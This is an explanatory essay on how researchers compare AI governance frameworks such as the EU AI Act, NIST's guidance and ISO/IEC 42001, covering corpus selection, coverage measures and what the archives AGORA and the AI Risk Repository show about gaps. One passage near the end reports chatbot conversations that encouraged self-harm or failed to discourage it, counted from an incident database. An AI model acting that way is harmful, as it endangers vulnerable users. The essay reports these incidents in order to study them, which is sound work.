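# How to compare AI governance frameworks, and what the comparisons show about gaps and fragmentation

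## What AI governance frameworks are, and how a scattered rule differs from a missing one

An AI governance framework is a document that sets rules, duties or guidance for the people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. Parliaments, government agencies, standards bodies, companies and groups of states write them, and they range from statutes that impose fines to one-page statements of principles. Researchers often look for what these documents leave out by comparing several in a table, with a column for each framework and a row for each topic, and treating the empty cells as gaps.

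But an empty cell can mean either that nobody has written a rule on the topic or that another body has, in a different document for other readers. A missing rule needs to be written, whereas a scattered rule needs to be connected to related rules, and one more document may only add to the scatter. Many people think scatter is the main problem. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, describes a patchwork of ethical frameworks, standards and regulations with overlapping demands. Testing that view requires some counting, which first requires a few definitions.

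### The kinds of framework

Six kinds turn up in most comparisons.

- Law. The EU AI Act, which the European Union published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots, for example) by their capabilities. It is binding, meaning that authorities can enforce it against those it addresses.
- Risk management guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide that divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.
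- Certifiable standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in December 2023, lists requirements for the way an organisation manages its AI. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation that adopts it can seek a certificate of compliance.
- Company safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in 2023 and has revised several times, ties the safeguards around its models to the dangerous capabilities those models show in testing.
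- Principles. The OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed five non-binding AI principles in 2019, among them transparency, safety and accountability.
- International commitment. Under the Hiroshima Process the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and in 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which companies report publicly on how they apply it.

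These labels don't show how a framework's legal status changes over time. The AI Act, for example, is only partly in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A table that marks the AI Act as covering high-risk systems therefore describes the text correctly, but companies don't have to follow those rules yet.

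NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the American guidance, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A comparison with a row for misinformation could thus lose an entry when the new version appears, even though its rows and scoring haven't changed. The OECD also updated its recommendation in 2023 and 2024, partly to make its definition of an AI system fit generative AI, according to The AI Journal's August 2025 article *Global AI Governance*. Each column in a comparison therefore needs a version and a date as well as the framework's name.

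There are other sensible ways to divide the field than these six kinds. Schiff sorts the same material into seven, and puts NIST's guide and ISO/IEC 42001 together as "organizational process standards", since both tell an organisation what procedures to run. The AI Journal separates them because only the ISO standard leads to a certificate. Schiff's grouping works for finding out what procedures exist, but separating the two is better for finding out whether an outsider ever checks them. Some documents fit neither scheme. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed an accord on 29 September 2026 in connection with a White House summit. The accord contains voluntary promises by several companies to one government, so it is neither a company's own policy nor an international commitment.

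### The anatomy of a comparison table

Every such table compares a set of frameworks, called the corpus, on a set of questions or topics, called the dimensions. Each cell holds the entry for one framework on one dimension, and a scoring rule defines what the entries mean. For example, a score of 0 might mean that the framework does not deal with the topic, 1 that it mentions the topic, and 2 that it sets out something specific to do.

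Let c(i,j) be the score of framework i on dimension j, and let n be the number of dimensions. The author also has to choose a threshold t, the lowest score that counts as covered.

- Single-framework coverage, S(i), is the share of dimensions that framework i covers by itself: the number of dimensions j with c(i,j) ≥ t, divided by n.
- Union coverage, U, is the share that at least one framework covers. For each dimension, take the highest score in the row; U is the number of rows where that highest score reaches t, divided by n.
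- Absence on a dimension means that no score in its row reaches t. The share of absent dimensions is 1 − U.

An invented example with three frameworks and six dimensions shows how far these measures can diverge.

| Dimension | Framework A | Framework B | Framework C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reporting of incidents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Records of training data | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
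| Notice to users | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaints and redress | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When t is 1, a mention counts as coverage. Each framework covers a different third of the dimensions, so average single-framework coverage is 33% and twelve of the eighteen cells hold a zero. Union coverage is still 100%, because every dimension appears in at least one framework, even though the typical framework misses two thirds of them.

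If B and C had dealt with the same two topics as A, the average would still be 33%, but union coverage would drop to 33% as well, and four topics would have no rule anywhere. In general, U is at least as large as the best single S(i) and at most as large as the sum of all the S(i), and it can't exceed 100%. Its value within those limits depends on how much the frameworks overlap. If a paper reports only the average, or only the number of empty cells, readers can't tell whether rules are scattered across frameworks or missing from all of them.

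The threshold matters just as much. If t is raised to 2 in the same table, so that only specific instructions count, A stays at 33%, B falls to 17% and C falls to zero. Union coverage falls to 50%, and notice to users, human oversight, and complaints and redress all become absent, even though the frameworks' texts have not changed. Adding up partial treatments would not change this, because U depends on the highest score and not on the total. Two documents that each mention redress in passing still give the reader no instructions about it.

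A published table can hold the names of frameworks instead of scores. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts more than 40 freely available frameworks that describe steps for responsible AI. Its two rows are the teams that might use them, a development and production team and a governance team of executives and owners. Its seven columns are what a framework focuses on: the components of an AI system (such as its data or model), the stages of its lifecycle, its characteristics (such as fairness), or some combination of these. Four of the fourteen cells are gray, which means that Narayanan and Schoeberl found no framework for that pairing of team and focus.

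Most of those gray cells reflect how the frameworks were sorted, not a lack of frameworks. For example, the cell for development teams and the lifecycle is gray because no framework for these teams deals with the lifecycle alone. Three frameworks for these teams deal with components and the lifecycle together, including Datasheets for Datasets, a well-known template for documenting training data. Filing each framework under every category it belongs to reduces the fourteen cells to six, two teams by three categories, and all six contain frameworks. The cell for development teams and the lifecycle has the fewest, with three.

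Narayanan and Schoeberl's matrix is for choosing a framework. They advise an organisation that lands on a gray cell to blend frameworks from other cells, look for new ones or write its own. Blending works only when the content the organisation needs is scattered across existing frameworks, rather than missing from all of them.

### Four meanings of fragmentation

Writers who call AI governance fragmented may have any of four conditions in mind, and a comparison table measures only one of them.

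Split content, the condition in the invented table, means that different documents deal with different topics, so a reader needs several to get the whole. Single-framework coverage is low, while union coverage is high. This is not necessarily a fault. Schiff cites a 2010 study by Biddle and colleagues, who counted more than 250 technical standards behind the design of a single laptop. Manufacturers can work with that many because each standard has a known place in the design, which raises the question of whether AI rules have anything similar.

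Much of what people complain about as fragmentation is nearly the opposite of split content. Schiff, who analysed over 500 AI standards, describes organisations that face competing and duplicate requirements and can't tell which are any good. In a table, this duplication would appear as full columns, with high single-framework coverage and high union coverage. If this problem also counts as fragmentation, its cause must be one of the other three conditions.

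Two documents can use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. Both happened in the United States after President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents, but it borrows the existing statutory definition of AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Laws, contracts and company policies can still use "AI" for the same systems. AI developers, meanwhile, typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some federal agencies have not switched, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

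A 2026 supervisory framework for bank examiners from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, covers testing, data governance, human control of automated decisions, and transparency, which comparisons routinely include. It presents these sections as rules for banks' use of "Super Intelligence". A researcher who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the framework and wrongly record its rules as missing, an error that a second search term would have prevented. NIST's topic page, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The agency last edited that page the day after the order.

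Frameworks can also converge on terms. The EU AI Act follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, as The AI Journal notes, and NIST adapted its own from the OECD's and an ISO standard. Because the three documents share much of their starting vocabulary, anyone who claims that the field lacks common terms needs to specify which ones it lacks.

Frameworks differ in membership, meaning who falls under each one. The AI Act binds companies that put AI systems on the EU market, including foreign ones. The OECD's principles address the governments that adhere to them and, through those governments, AI developers and users. A company's safety framework governs that company. The AI Journal reports that all 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, endorsed its recommendation on AI ethics, while the Hiroshima Process began with seven countries. If A in the invented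 table is a European statute, B the internal policy of an American company and C a code for Japanese hospitals, union coverage is still 100%, but possibly no organisation falls under more than a third of it. Coverage for one actor, the share of dimensions covered by the frameworks that apply to a particular company or person, must therefore be counted separately.

The last condition is a missing link between documents. Two documents may cover neighbouring topics, in the same terms and for the same companies, without either one showing how work done under it counts under the other. One kind of link is a crosswalk, which maps individual requirements in one framework to those in another. NIST has published crosswalks from its risk framework to both the OECD's recommendation and ISO/IEC 42001. A legal reference goes further. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard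 (a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

That second link is still mostly a plan. According to the European Parliament briefing, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards. One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead, which does not carry the presumption. The law therefore relies on standards, few of which exist, and no score in a table of topics would reveal that weakness. A table with frameworks along both sides and the links between them in the cells would show it.

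The four conditions can occur separately. A law and its supporting standards may divide the content between them and still work as one system if the references between them are good. Two frameworks may cover the same topics and require twice the paperwork because nobody has matched their terms. For policy purposes, fragmentation means both that coverage is spread across separate frameworks with different terms, members or duties, and that the connections between them are weak.

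### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim that AI governance is fragmented rather than absent means that most concerns are covered by at least one framework, but the frameworks are separate and poorly connected. In the notation above, the claim has three parts, any of which could be false: U is high, most of the S(i) are well below it, and the links are few or weak.

The plainest evidence against the claim that most concerns are covered by scattered rules would be concerns that no framework mentions. If a large and varied corpus contains no framework that addresses a concern, even when a bare mention counts and the search terms are broad enough to catch renamed documents, then the rule is missing, and connecting existing frameworks will not supply it. One such concern would not refute a claim about "most" concerns, but many would, particularly if separate research teams using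 different lists of dimensions kept finding the same ones.

A less obvious problem would be coverage that falls sharply under a stricter test. Suppose union coverage is 95% when a mention is enough, but 40% when the framework must tell somebody to do something. The field would then have many statements of concern but few rules, and calling it "fragmented" would understate the problem. Similarly, a topic that appears only in voluntary documents is covered in a sense, but no enforceable duty applies to it.

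Evidence could also show that AI governance is not fragmented. Companies would not face fragmentation if a single framework covered nearly everything for them. Nor would the content be fragmented if it were split across several documents but connected by many reliable crosswalks and legal references.

An author testing the claim can make it true in advance. Adding a framework to the corpus never lowers union coverage, so as the number of AI rules grows, coverage can only rise or stay the same, provided the older documents remain in the count. With a low enough threshold and dimensions as broad as "safety", it will approach 100% whatever the state of the rules. A strict threshold and very narrow dimensions can just as easily make rules appear to be missing. The claim can be refuted only if the corpus, dimensions and threshold are fixed, with reasons, before anyone fills in the cells.

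## Setting the question and choosing which frameworks to include

Whether AI rules have a gap depends on who is asking. The question "Is AI in hiring regulated?" has different answers for a company that sells hiring software to employers in France, an applicant whom the software rejected, and a political scientist who wants to know what legislators worry about. Each needs a different set of documents, so a table made for one can mislead the other two.

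Researchers who turn statutes into data for public health studies face the same difficulty, and their order of work carries over well. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) advises them to define the question and the scope carefully, refine the coding scheme in rounds, check quality closely, and publish the protocol and codebook along with the data. For AI frameworks, the steps that come before any scoring are these:

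1. Write down the question and who will use the answer.
2. Fix the actor, the jurisdiction and the date. "A company that trains large models and sells them in the EU, as of 1 December 2026" is specific enough to decide whether a document belongs. "AI developers" is not.
3. Write the inclusion rules before reading the documents. An author who already knows what each document covers can add or drop a few until the desired gap appears. It makes sense to try the rules on a small sample first, but if a rule then changes, the new rule has to apply to every document, and the change belongs in the record.
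4. Record the version of each document, the day of retrieval, and every exclusion with its reason. Readers can then check whether an empty row comes from the world or from an exclusion.

In a study that follows the law over time, researchers have to code a law again each time it changes, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Module 5*, a training unit on coding law. The EU AI Act would therefore need separate entries for the text before and after the 2026 amendment that postponed its high-risk rules.

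### Three questions and the documents they need

If the question is what a developer must do, the comparison needs to include all binding documents that are in force and apply to that developer, in any language, including general laws that never mention AI. It should exclude voluntary documents unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The corpus has to be complete because overlooking a single statute can lead to a fine, so it should be judged by how fully it covers that one developer's obligations.

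If the question is what governments attend to, a failed bill is good evidence, because somebody thought the topic worth a draft. National strategies and non-binding guidance count too. Laws that predate modern AI don't, because they don't show how much attention AI gets. The corpus has to cover governments evenly, even if it is incomplete. If it holds every bill from one legislature and only the famous laws of the others, the results will mostly reflect that one legislature. For a worldwide answer, a better starting point may be the OECD's Policy Navigator, which lists policies from more than 80 countries, according to *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

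A comparison meant to show where a new proposal fits should include the frameworks most similar to it, whatever their legal status or country of origin. For a new template for documenting training data, these would be Datasheets for Datasets and similar templates. A column for the OECD's five principles in the comparison table would be nearly empty and would make the template look more original than it is.

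### What the wrong documents do to a table

Suppose a company sells hiring software in a country with two official languages, English and French, and wants to know its legal duties today. In this invented example, five documents look relevant.

| Dimension | Ethics principles (voluntary) | AI bill (pending) | AI statute (in force) | Agency rule on AI (in force, French only) | Discrimination law (in force, no mention of AI) |
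|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Notice to applicants | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Reporting of faults | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Energy use | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Compensation for unfair rejection | no | no | no | no | yes |

The right corpus for the company's question is the last three columns. Together they cover testing, notice and compensation, so union coverage is 60%. Adding the principles fills the row for energy use and raises coverage to 80%, although the company has no duties concerning energy. Adding the bill instead fills the row for faults and also gives 80%. If the researcher can't read French, the row for notice is empty and coverage drops to 40%. Leaving out the discrimination law instead empties the row for compensation and also gives 40%.

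These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't show that the corpus is sound. A researcher who collects English documents about AI, whatever their legal status, gets the first three columns and a union coverage of 80%, which is not very far from the correct 60%. But three of the five rows are wrong. Faults and energy use look covered when no duty exists, and compensation looks like a gap when applicants already have a right to it. Notice looks covered only because the voluntary principles mention it.

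*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) objects to using "AI regulation" for both voluntary and binding documents. It cites the UK's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no legally binding requirements, whereas the EU AI Act carries financial penalties. People who see both called "AI regulation" may believe that they have legal protection when they don't.

That paper accordingly covers only binding instruments and compares five: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's AI and Data Act, and a Brazilian bill. By the time it appeared, President Trump had revoked the order, the Canadian bill had stalled, and the Brazilian one had passed only the Senate, so only the European and Chinese texts were law. The paper notes all this and has an entry for legal status, but its American column still includes a duty to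 report the computing power used to train large models, which had already ended. Its selection rule also admitted frameworks that were "nearing implementation", a test that is hard to apply to bills, as the Canadian one showed.

Recording the status of every document takes little work and helps prevent misleading counts. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) does this in its list of AI policies, which has eight items for Brazil: a national plan, the bill just mentioned, four bills still in the Senate, and two that failed there. A table that counted all eight alike would make Brazil look heavily regulated, though the list shows none of them as an enacted law.

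Whether to exclude proposals depends on the question. *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, covers only state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, and concludes that they do not form the dire "patchwork" that the Trump administration complains of. Enacted laws are the right ones to compare when asking about a company's present duties. But they can't settle what duties the company will have in two years, which is often what worries people who complain of a patchwork.

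American regulators apply a good deal of general law to AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission has clarified how the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company uses AI to deny someone a job, a home, credit or insurance. A corpus of AI laws would omit that statute.

### AGORA, and what it leaves out

Several recent comparisons start from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, instead of a newly collected set of documents. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs AGORA through its Emerging Technology Observatory. AGORA is a good test of the points above because its staff publish their rules.

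*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the archive's main inclusion rule, which admits a law, standard or other governance document if it deals "directly and substantively" with how people build or use AI. "Substantively" rules out passing mentions and text with no legal effect, such as the findings that open many bills in Congress. A document doesn't have to use the words "artificial intelligence". Machine learning and algorithmic decision-making also count, so a rule on driverless cars can qualify, and a document shouldn't be missed just because it uses the US government's new label, "super intelligence". When the archive opened, one screener decided whether each document belonged, consulting colleagues on hard cases, while two people worked on its thematic tags, so a wrongly excluded document was harder to catch than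 a wrong tag.

The word "directly" excludes most general law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is left out, for example, but a federal guidance document that applies the Act to discriminatory AI may be included. Arnold and colleagues explain that the older laws that bear on AI are a "potentially unbounded set" and that people can dispute whether each one applies. That seems reasonable for an archive with limited staff. In a comparison table, though, the entry for discrimination then depends on whether an agency has written about AI, not on whether discrimination is illegal. If the agency withdrew its guidance, the entry could become empty without any change to the Act.

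This is most likely to affect fields with a lot of older law. It may partly explain why finance and health care look thinly covered in the 684 US federal documents that Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. Rows for employment rights or copyright are likely to have the same problem. Whenever a row comes out empty, an author can search the general laws that bear on it for one kind of company in one country, because that set is usually bounded even if the full set of general laws may not be.

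The archive's contents are also much narrower than its scope. In July 2024, 140 of the 168 documents with complete annotations were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. AGORA has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, but over half still come from Congress, according to *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), which tested a question-answering system on the archive. The imbalance exists because of the collection policy. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff aim to include every federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, enacted or proposed, and every executive order. They collect documents from US states and other countries as they come across them, and don't promise that these are representative. The archive also concentrates on documents in English.

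So a row with many American entries and no Japanese ones may only reflect where the screeners looked. Missing documents can also go unnoticed. When the question-answering system got questions about policies that AGORA didn't yet contain, it often retrieved related but outdated documents and gave confident wrong answers based on them. It also sometimes used the wrong country's rules, because governments borrow each other's wording.

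Legal status needs even more care. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents by risk, sector, status and other features. It reports that of the documents it classes as hard law, meaning legally enforceable obligations, only 43% are enacted, while 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals. "Hard law" here describes the type of document, not whether it is in force, so filtering on that label alone returns more than twice as many documents as have been enacted. Elsewhere the MIT group says the archive consists mostly of proposed documents, which fits these figures if most of the defunct ones are bills that died. AGORA also labels laws "enacted" when they have yet to take effect.

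Including only enacted law introduces a different distortion. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines the 147 documents in the AGORA archive that come from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the huge annual laws that authorise military spending, and 36 come from 19 other laws. AGORA's staff split such large laws into separate documents by section or topic, so a handful of defence acts account for most of the entries, whereas a count of whole statutes would put the other laws in the majority.

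Military and public safety uses are, unsurprisingly, the most common application in this set. Security is the most frequent risk concept, which the Emerging Technology Observatory attributes to the defence laws. Most of the 147 documents commission studies, fund research, convene people or call for more governance documents, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. One section requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to design a pilot programme for optimising aerial refuelling. This is binding law about AI, but it requires nothing of private developers. AGORA records whether a document applies mainly to government or to the private sector, and a table of company duties needs to be filtered by that field as well as by status.

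The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns beside its charts that its archive consists mainly of English-language documents from American government bodies, most of them federal, and that the patterns "should not be taken as representative of the global AI governance landscape". The same warning accompanies its finding that public administration, research, information and national security get the most coverage, while hotels, restaurants and real estate get the least. That finding is useful as a description of what American federal authorities write about, but it is weak evidence that hotels lack rules for AI, because a hotel that screens job applicants with software still has to obey discrimination law.

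AGORA also keeps changing. The Emerging Technology Observatory's roundup for June 2026, *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs*, reports 67 additions in four months. One was Ghana's national AI strategy, which dates from October 2023. A researcher who downloaded the archive at the end of 2025 and filtered for documents issued by then would have missed it. The download date therefore matters as much as the document dates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives its download date as 23 March 2026.

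### A matrix for someone who has to choose

Narayanan and Schoeberl's matrix also comes from CSET but is meant for a quite different user, someone inside an organisation who needs to pick a framework and start work. It therefore covers only frameworks that are free to access and give practical steps. It leaves out regulation, which organisations can't choose, and formal standards, many of which are paywalled. It also excludes bare lists of principles and guidance for organisations that buy AI instead of building it.

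They began their search for candidates with three well-known documentation templates: Datasheets for Datasets, Model Cards and FactSheets. They followed the references in these papers, checked the 50 most-cited works that cite them, searched eight AI newsletters published between January 2021 and June 2022, and took suggestions from colleagues. Starting from documentation templates tends to turn up more of the same. The other sources seem to have partly offset this bias, since the largest group in the finished matrix consists of frameworks about characteristics such as fairness and privacy. The newsletter search is now more than four years old, so anyone choosing a framework today would have to repeat it.

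Narayanan and Schoeberl describe three imaginary users. A data scientist who wants to document a model's datasets chooses Datasheets for Datasets. An executive who wants ethical practices across a company might choose Salesforce's AI Ethics Maturity Model. A lawyer drafting data protection policies can use the Aletheia Framework, from the engine maker Rolls-Royce, to prepare questions for the engineers. The matrix doesn't include data protection law, so the lawyer will have to look that up elsewhere.

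An incomplete corpus does little harm to these users. If the search missed a better template than Datasheets, the data scientist gets a slightly worse tool. Citing the same matrix to show that a topic has no rules is much riskier, because one overlooked statute would refute the claim, and the matrix excludes all statutes by design.

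## Choosing the dimensions, and how their source decides which gaps appear

Once the corpus is fixed, researchers choose the dimensions on which to compare the frameworks. A comparison can show a gap only in a dimension it includes, so the source of the dimensions limits which gaps can appear. Researchers usually draw them from all the frameworks under comparison, from one of them, or from a source outside the corpus, such as a record of past harms.

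An invented example shows how much the source of the dimensions matters. Frameworks A and B each cover ten topics and share five, so together they cover fifteen. A list of past accidents suggests ten topics. Only A covers two of these, only B covers one, both cover two, and neither covers the other five.

| Source of the dimensions | Number of dimensions | Coverage by A | Coverage by B | Union coverage |
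|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 10 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Framework B | 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B pooled | 15 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Past accidents | 10 | 40% | 30% | 50% |

A and B stay the same from line to line. Each framework looks half finished when measured against the other's list, and only the accident list includes topics that both miss. The accident list isn't neutral either, because it leaves out ten of the fifteen topics the two frameworks cover, so most of their content doesn't count.

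### Dimensions from all the compared frameworks

If a mention counts as coverage, the pooled list has 100% union coverage by construction, regardless of how good the frameworks are. Every dimension j on the list came from some framework i in the corpus, so c(i,j) is at least 1, a mention, and no row can be empty.

A pooled list can still measure how thinly coverage is spread. Each dimension comes from at least one of the m frameworks, so the average share of dimensions that a single framework covers can't fall below 1/m. It reaches 100% if every framework covers every dimension. The value between those limits depends on the frameworks, so it is a real finding. A stricter threshold for coverage can also show that no framework covers a dimension on the list, but no threshold can reveal a topic that none of the frameworks mentions.

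A widely cited pooled list of AI risks comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks. The researchers' original search turned up 17,288 records and led to 43 of these documents. They later added the other 31 on experts' recommendation.

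They sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. They took a published taxonomy, tried to file a sample of the risks under its headings, and repeatedly revised the headings until all the relevant risks fit. The taxonomy they started from was a 2022 list of language model risks by researchers at DeepMind, which had six areas. They picked it because it was widely cited and fairly comprehensive. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The finished list has seven domains and 24 subdomains, including unfair discrimination, fraud and scams, environmental harm, and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

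Each document covers an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. AI welfare and rights, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appears in two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of documents.

A single framework covers 33% of the subdomains on average, and the best document covers 83%. Together the documents necessarily cover 100%, because the DeepMind taxonomy is itself in the corpus and every later change made room for risks from the other documents. The 33% average is still informative, since it could have been as low as 1/74, or about 1.4%. It also means that the average subdomain appears in around 25 documents and is missing from the other two-thirds, so coverage is duplicated as well as scattered.

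The rare topics are on the list only because somebody had written about them, so they are not absences. Multi-agent risks are an example. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's note on an earlier update, reports that the researchers added the multi-agent subdomain in the same update as 22 new frameworks, which brought the total to 65. Until then the list had 23 rows, and nothing in it showed that a topic was missing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the next version that December, which added nine frameworks but left the list at 24 rows. This may mean that writers of taxonomies are running out of new kinds of risk, or that the headings are broad enough to absorb new kinds, since the coders file each risk under the single most relevant subdomain.

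The inclusion rules are another reason the topic is rare. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, under a rule they added after registering their protocol, so a long report devoted entirely to AI welfare would not count. The 3% measures how often general lists include the topic, not how much has been written about it.

The averages also don't apply to companies or laws, because most of the 74 documents are research papers, which classify risks without necessarily setting duties for anyone. The researchers measured how much the average risk taxonomy leaves out, but when the Repository first came out, FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported the result as companies overlooking, on average, nearly two-thirds of the Repository's subdomains.

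Lists of remedies have the same limit. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, took 831 measures against AI risk from 13 documents and grouped them under 23 headings, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A table with these headings as rows could show that one of the 13 documents lacks whistleblower protection, but it could not show a topic missing from all 13, because the headings come from the documents themselves. Two long documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures and probably influenced the headings more than the rest. Sixteen measures fit under no heading and would be left out of the table, so a pooled list can also lose topics that the frameworks contain.

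A list of dimensions pooled from one corpus can serve as an external list for another. The MIT AI Risk Repository team also applied its 24 subdomains to about 1,000 documents in AGORA. The subdomains didn't come from those documents, so any of them could have had no coverage. The subdomains covered by the fewest documents were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation, and environmental harm.

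The language model that coded the documents tended to overstate their coverage when they used governance-related language, which hides gaps. It also misapplied the subdomain "governance failure", and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the subdomain's high score is unusable. AGORA omits most general law, so the low counts for power centralisation and environmental harm exclude ordinary competition and environmental statutes.

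### Dimensions from one framework

If all the rows come from one framework, that framework and the union of all the frameworks both score 100%, and gaps can appear only in the other frameworks. Topics that the other frameworks cover but this one lacks have no row, so the comparison can't show them as gaps. Authors who take the rows from their own framework will therefore get a result that favors it.

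A list of dimensions taken from one framework is still right for some questions. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may want to know what else it must do to comply with the EU AI Act. The rows should then be the Act's requirements, because the company has to meet only those. The table would show how far the ISO standard falls short of the Act. It would not show that the standard is incomplete in general, since the Act would also have gaps if the rows came from the standard.

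A missing dimension can also distort the results for other dimensions. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documentation pages for AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It sorted these risks once with the MIT list and once with a DeepMind taxonomy. On the MIT list, 44% of the risks concerned discrimination and toxicity and 37% concerned technical failures and limitations. The DeepMind taxonomy had no category for technical failures. Risks without a clear place ended up under "representation and toxicity", which accounted for over 62% of the risks.

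Someone who saw only the second result would overestimate how preoccupied developers are with bias. The instructions contributed to the problem by asking the coder, a language model, to choose the most suitable category for each risk. A "none of these" option would have caught many of the risks that didn't fit, and the number placed there would have shown how badly the list fitted the material.

### Recorded harms

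Dimensions taken from recorded harms don't depend on what framework writers thought of. The usual source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and harms. Rao and colleagues compared the 869 incidents it contained as of January 2025 with the risks in developers' model cards and in an earlier version of the MIT Repository.

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
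|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents. A comparison based on incidents will therefore probably include several rows on fraud and perhaps none on inequality, while one based on researchers' lists will do nearly the reverse.

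Slow, widespread harms rarely become news stories, which is why Rao and colleagues call the researchers' emphasis forward-looking. The gap in the last row of the table therefore doesn't mean that the researchers worry too much. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) likewise say that incident databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or diffuse ones. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts incidents by the MIT categories, socioeconomic and environmental harm never accounts for more than three reports a year.

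The mix of incidents also changes quickly, so a list made from one year's news could be out of date the next. Malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker but 57% of those from 2025. About three-quarters of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

Incident counts are a poor guide to how much a row matters. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but some of the 2025 entries covered many cases, and the twelve represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Even a correct count would not separate how often people report a harm from how many people use the systems and how often use leads to harm.

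Rao and colleagues' method has another drawback as a source of dimensions, because they sorted the incidents into existing categories and so could find that a category was fuller than expected but not that one was missing. Researchers at CSET read reports from the same database without starting from a list of harm types, and derived six mechanisms by which AI use leads to harm. They warn that safeguards aimed only at the model can neglect harms from the way an organisation integrates AI into its work. A row on integration would test whether frameworks address these harms, which a row on discrimination or privacy might not.

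### Legal duties

A list of duties is useful because each row already states what somebody must do. But it counts as an outside list only if the laws it comes from are not in the corpus. If an author compares the EU AI Act with two other frameworks, the list is pooled when the duties come from all three, and the Act will look complete when they all come from the Act.

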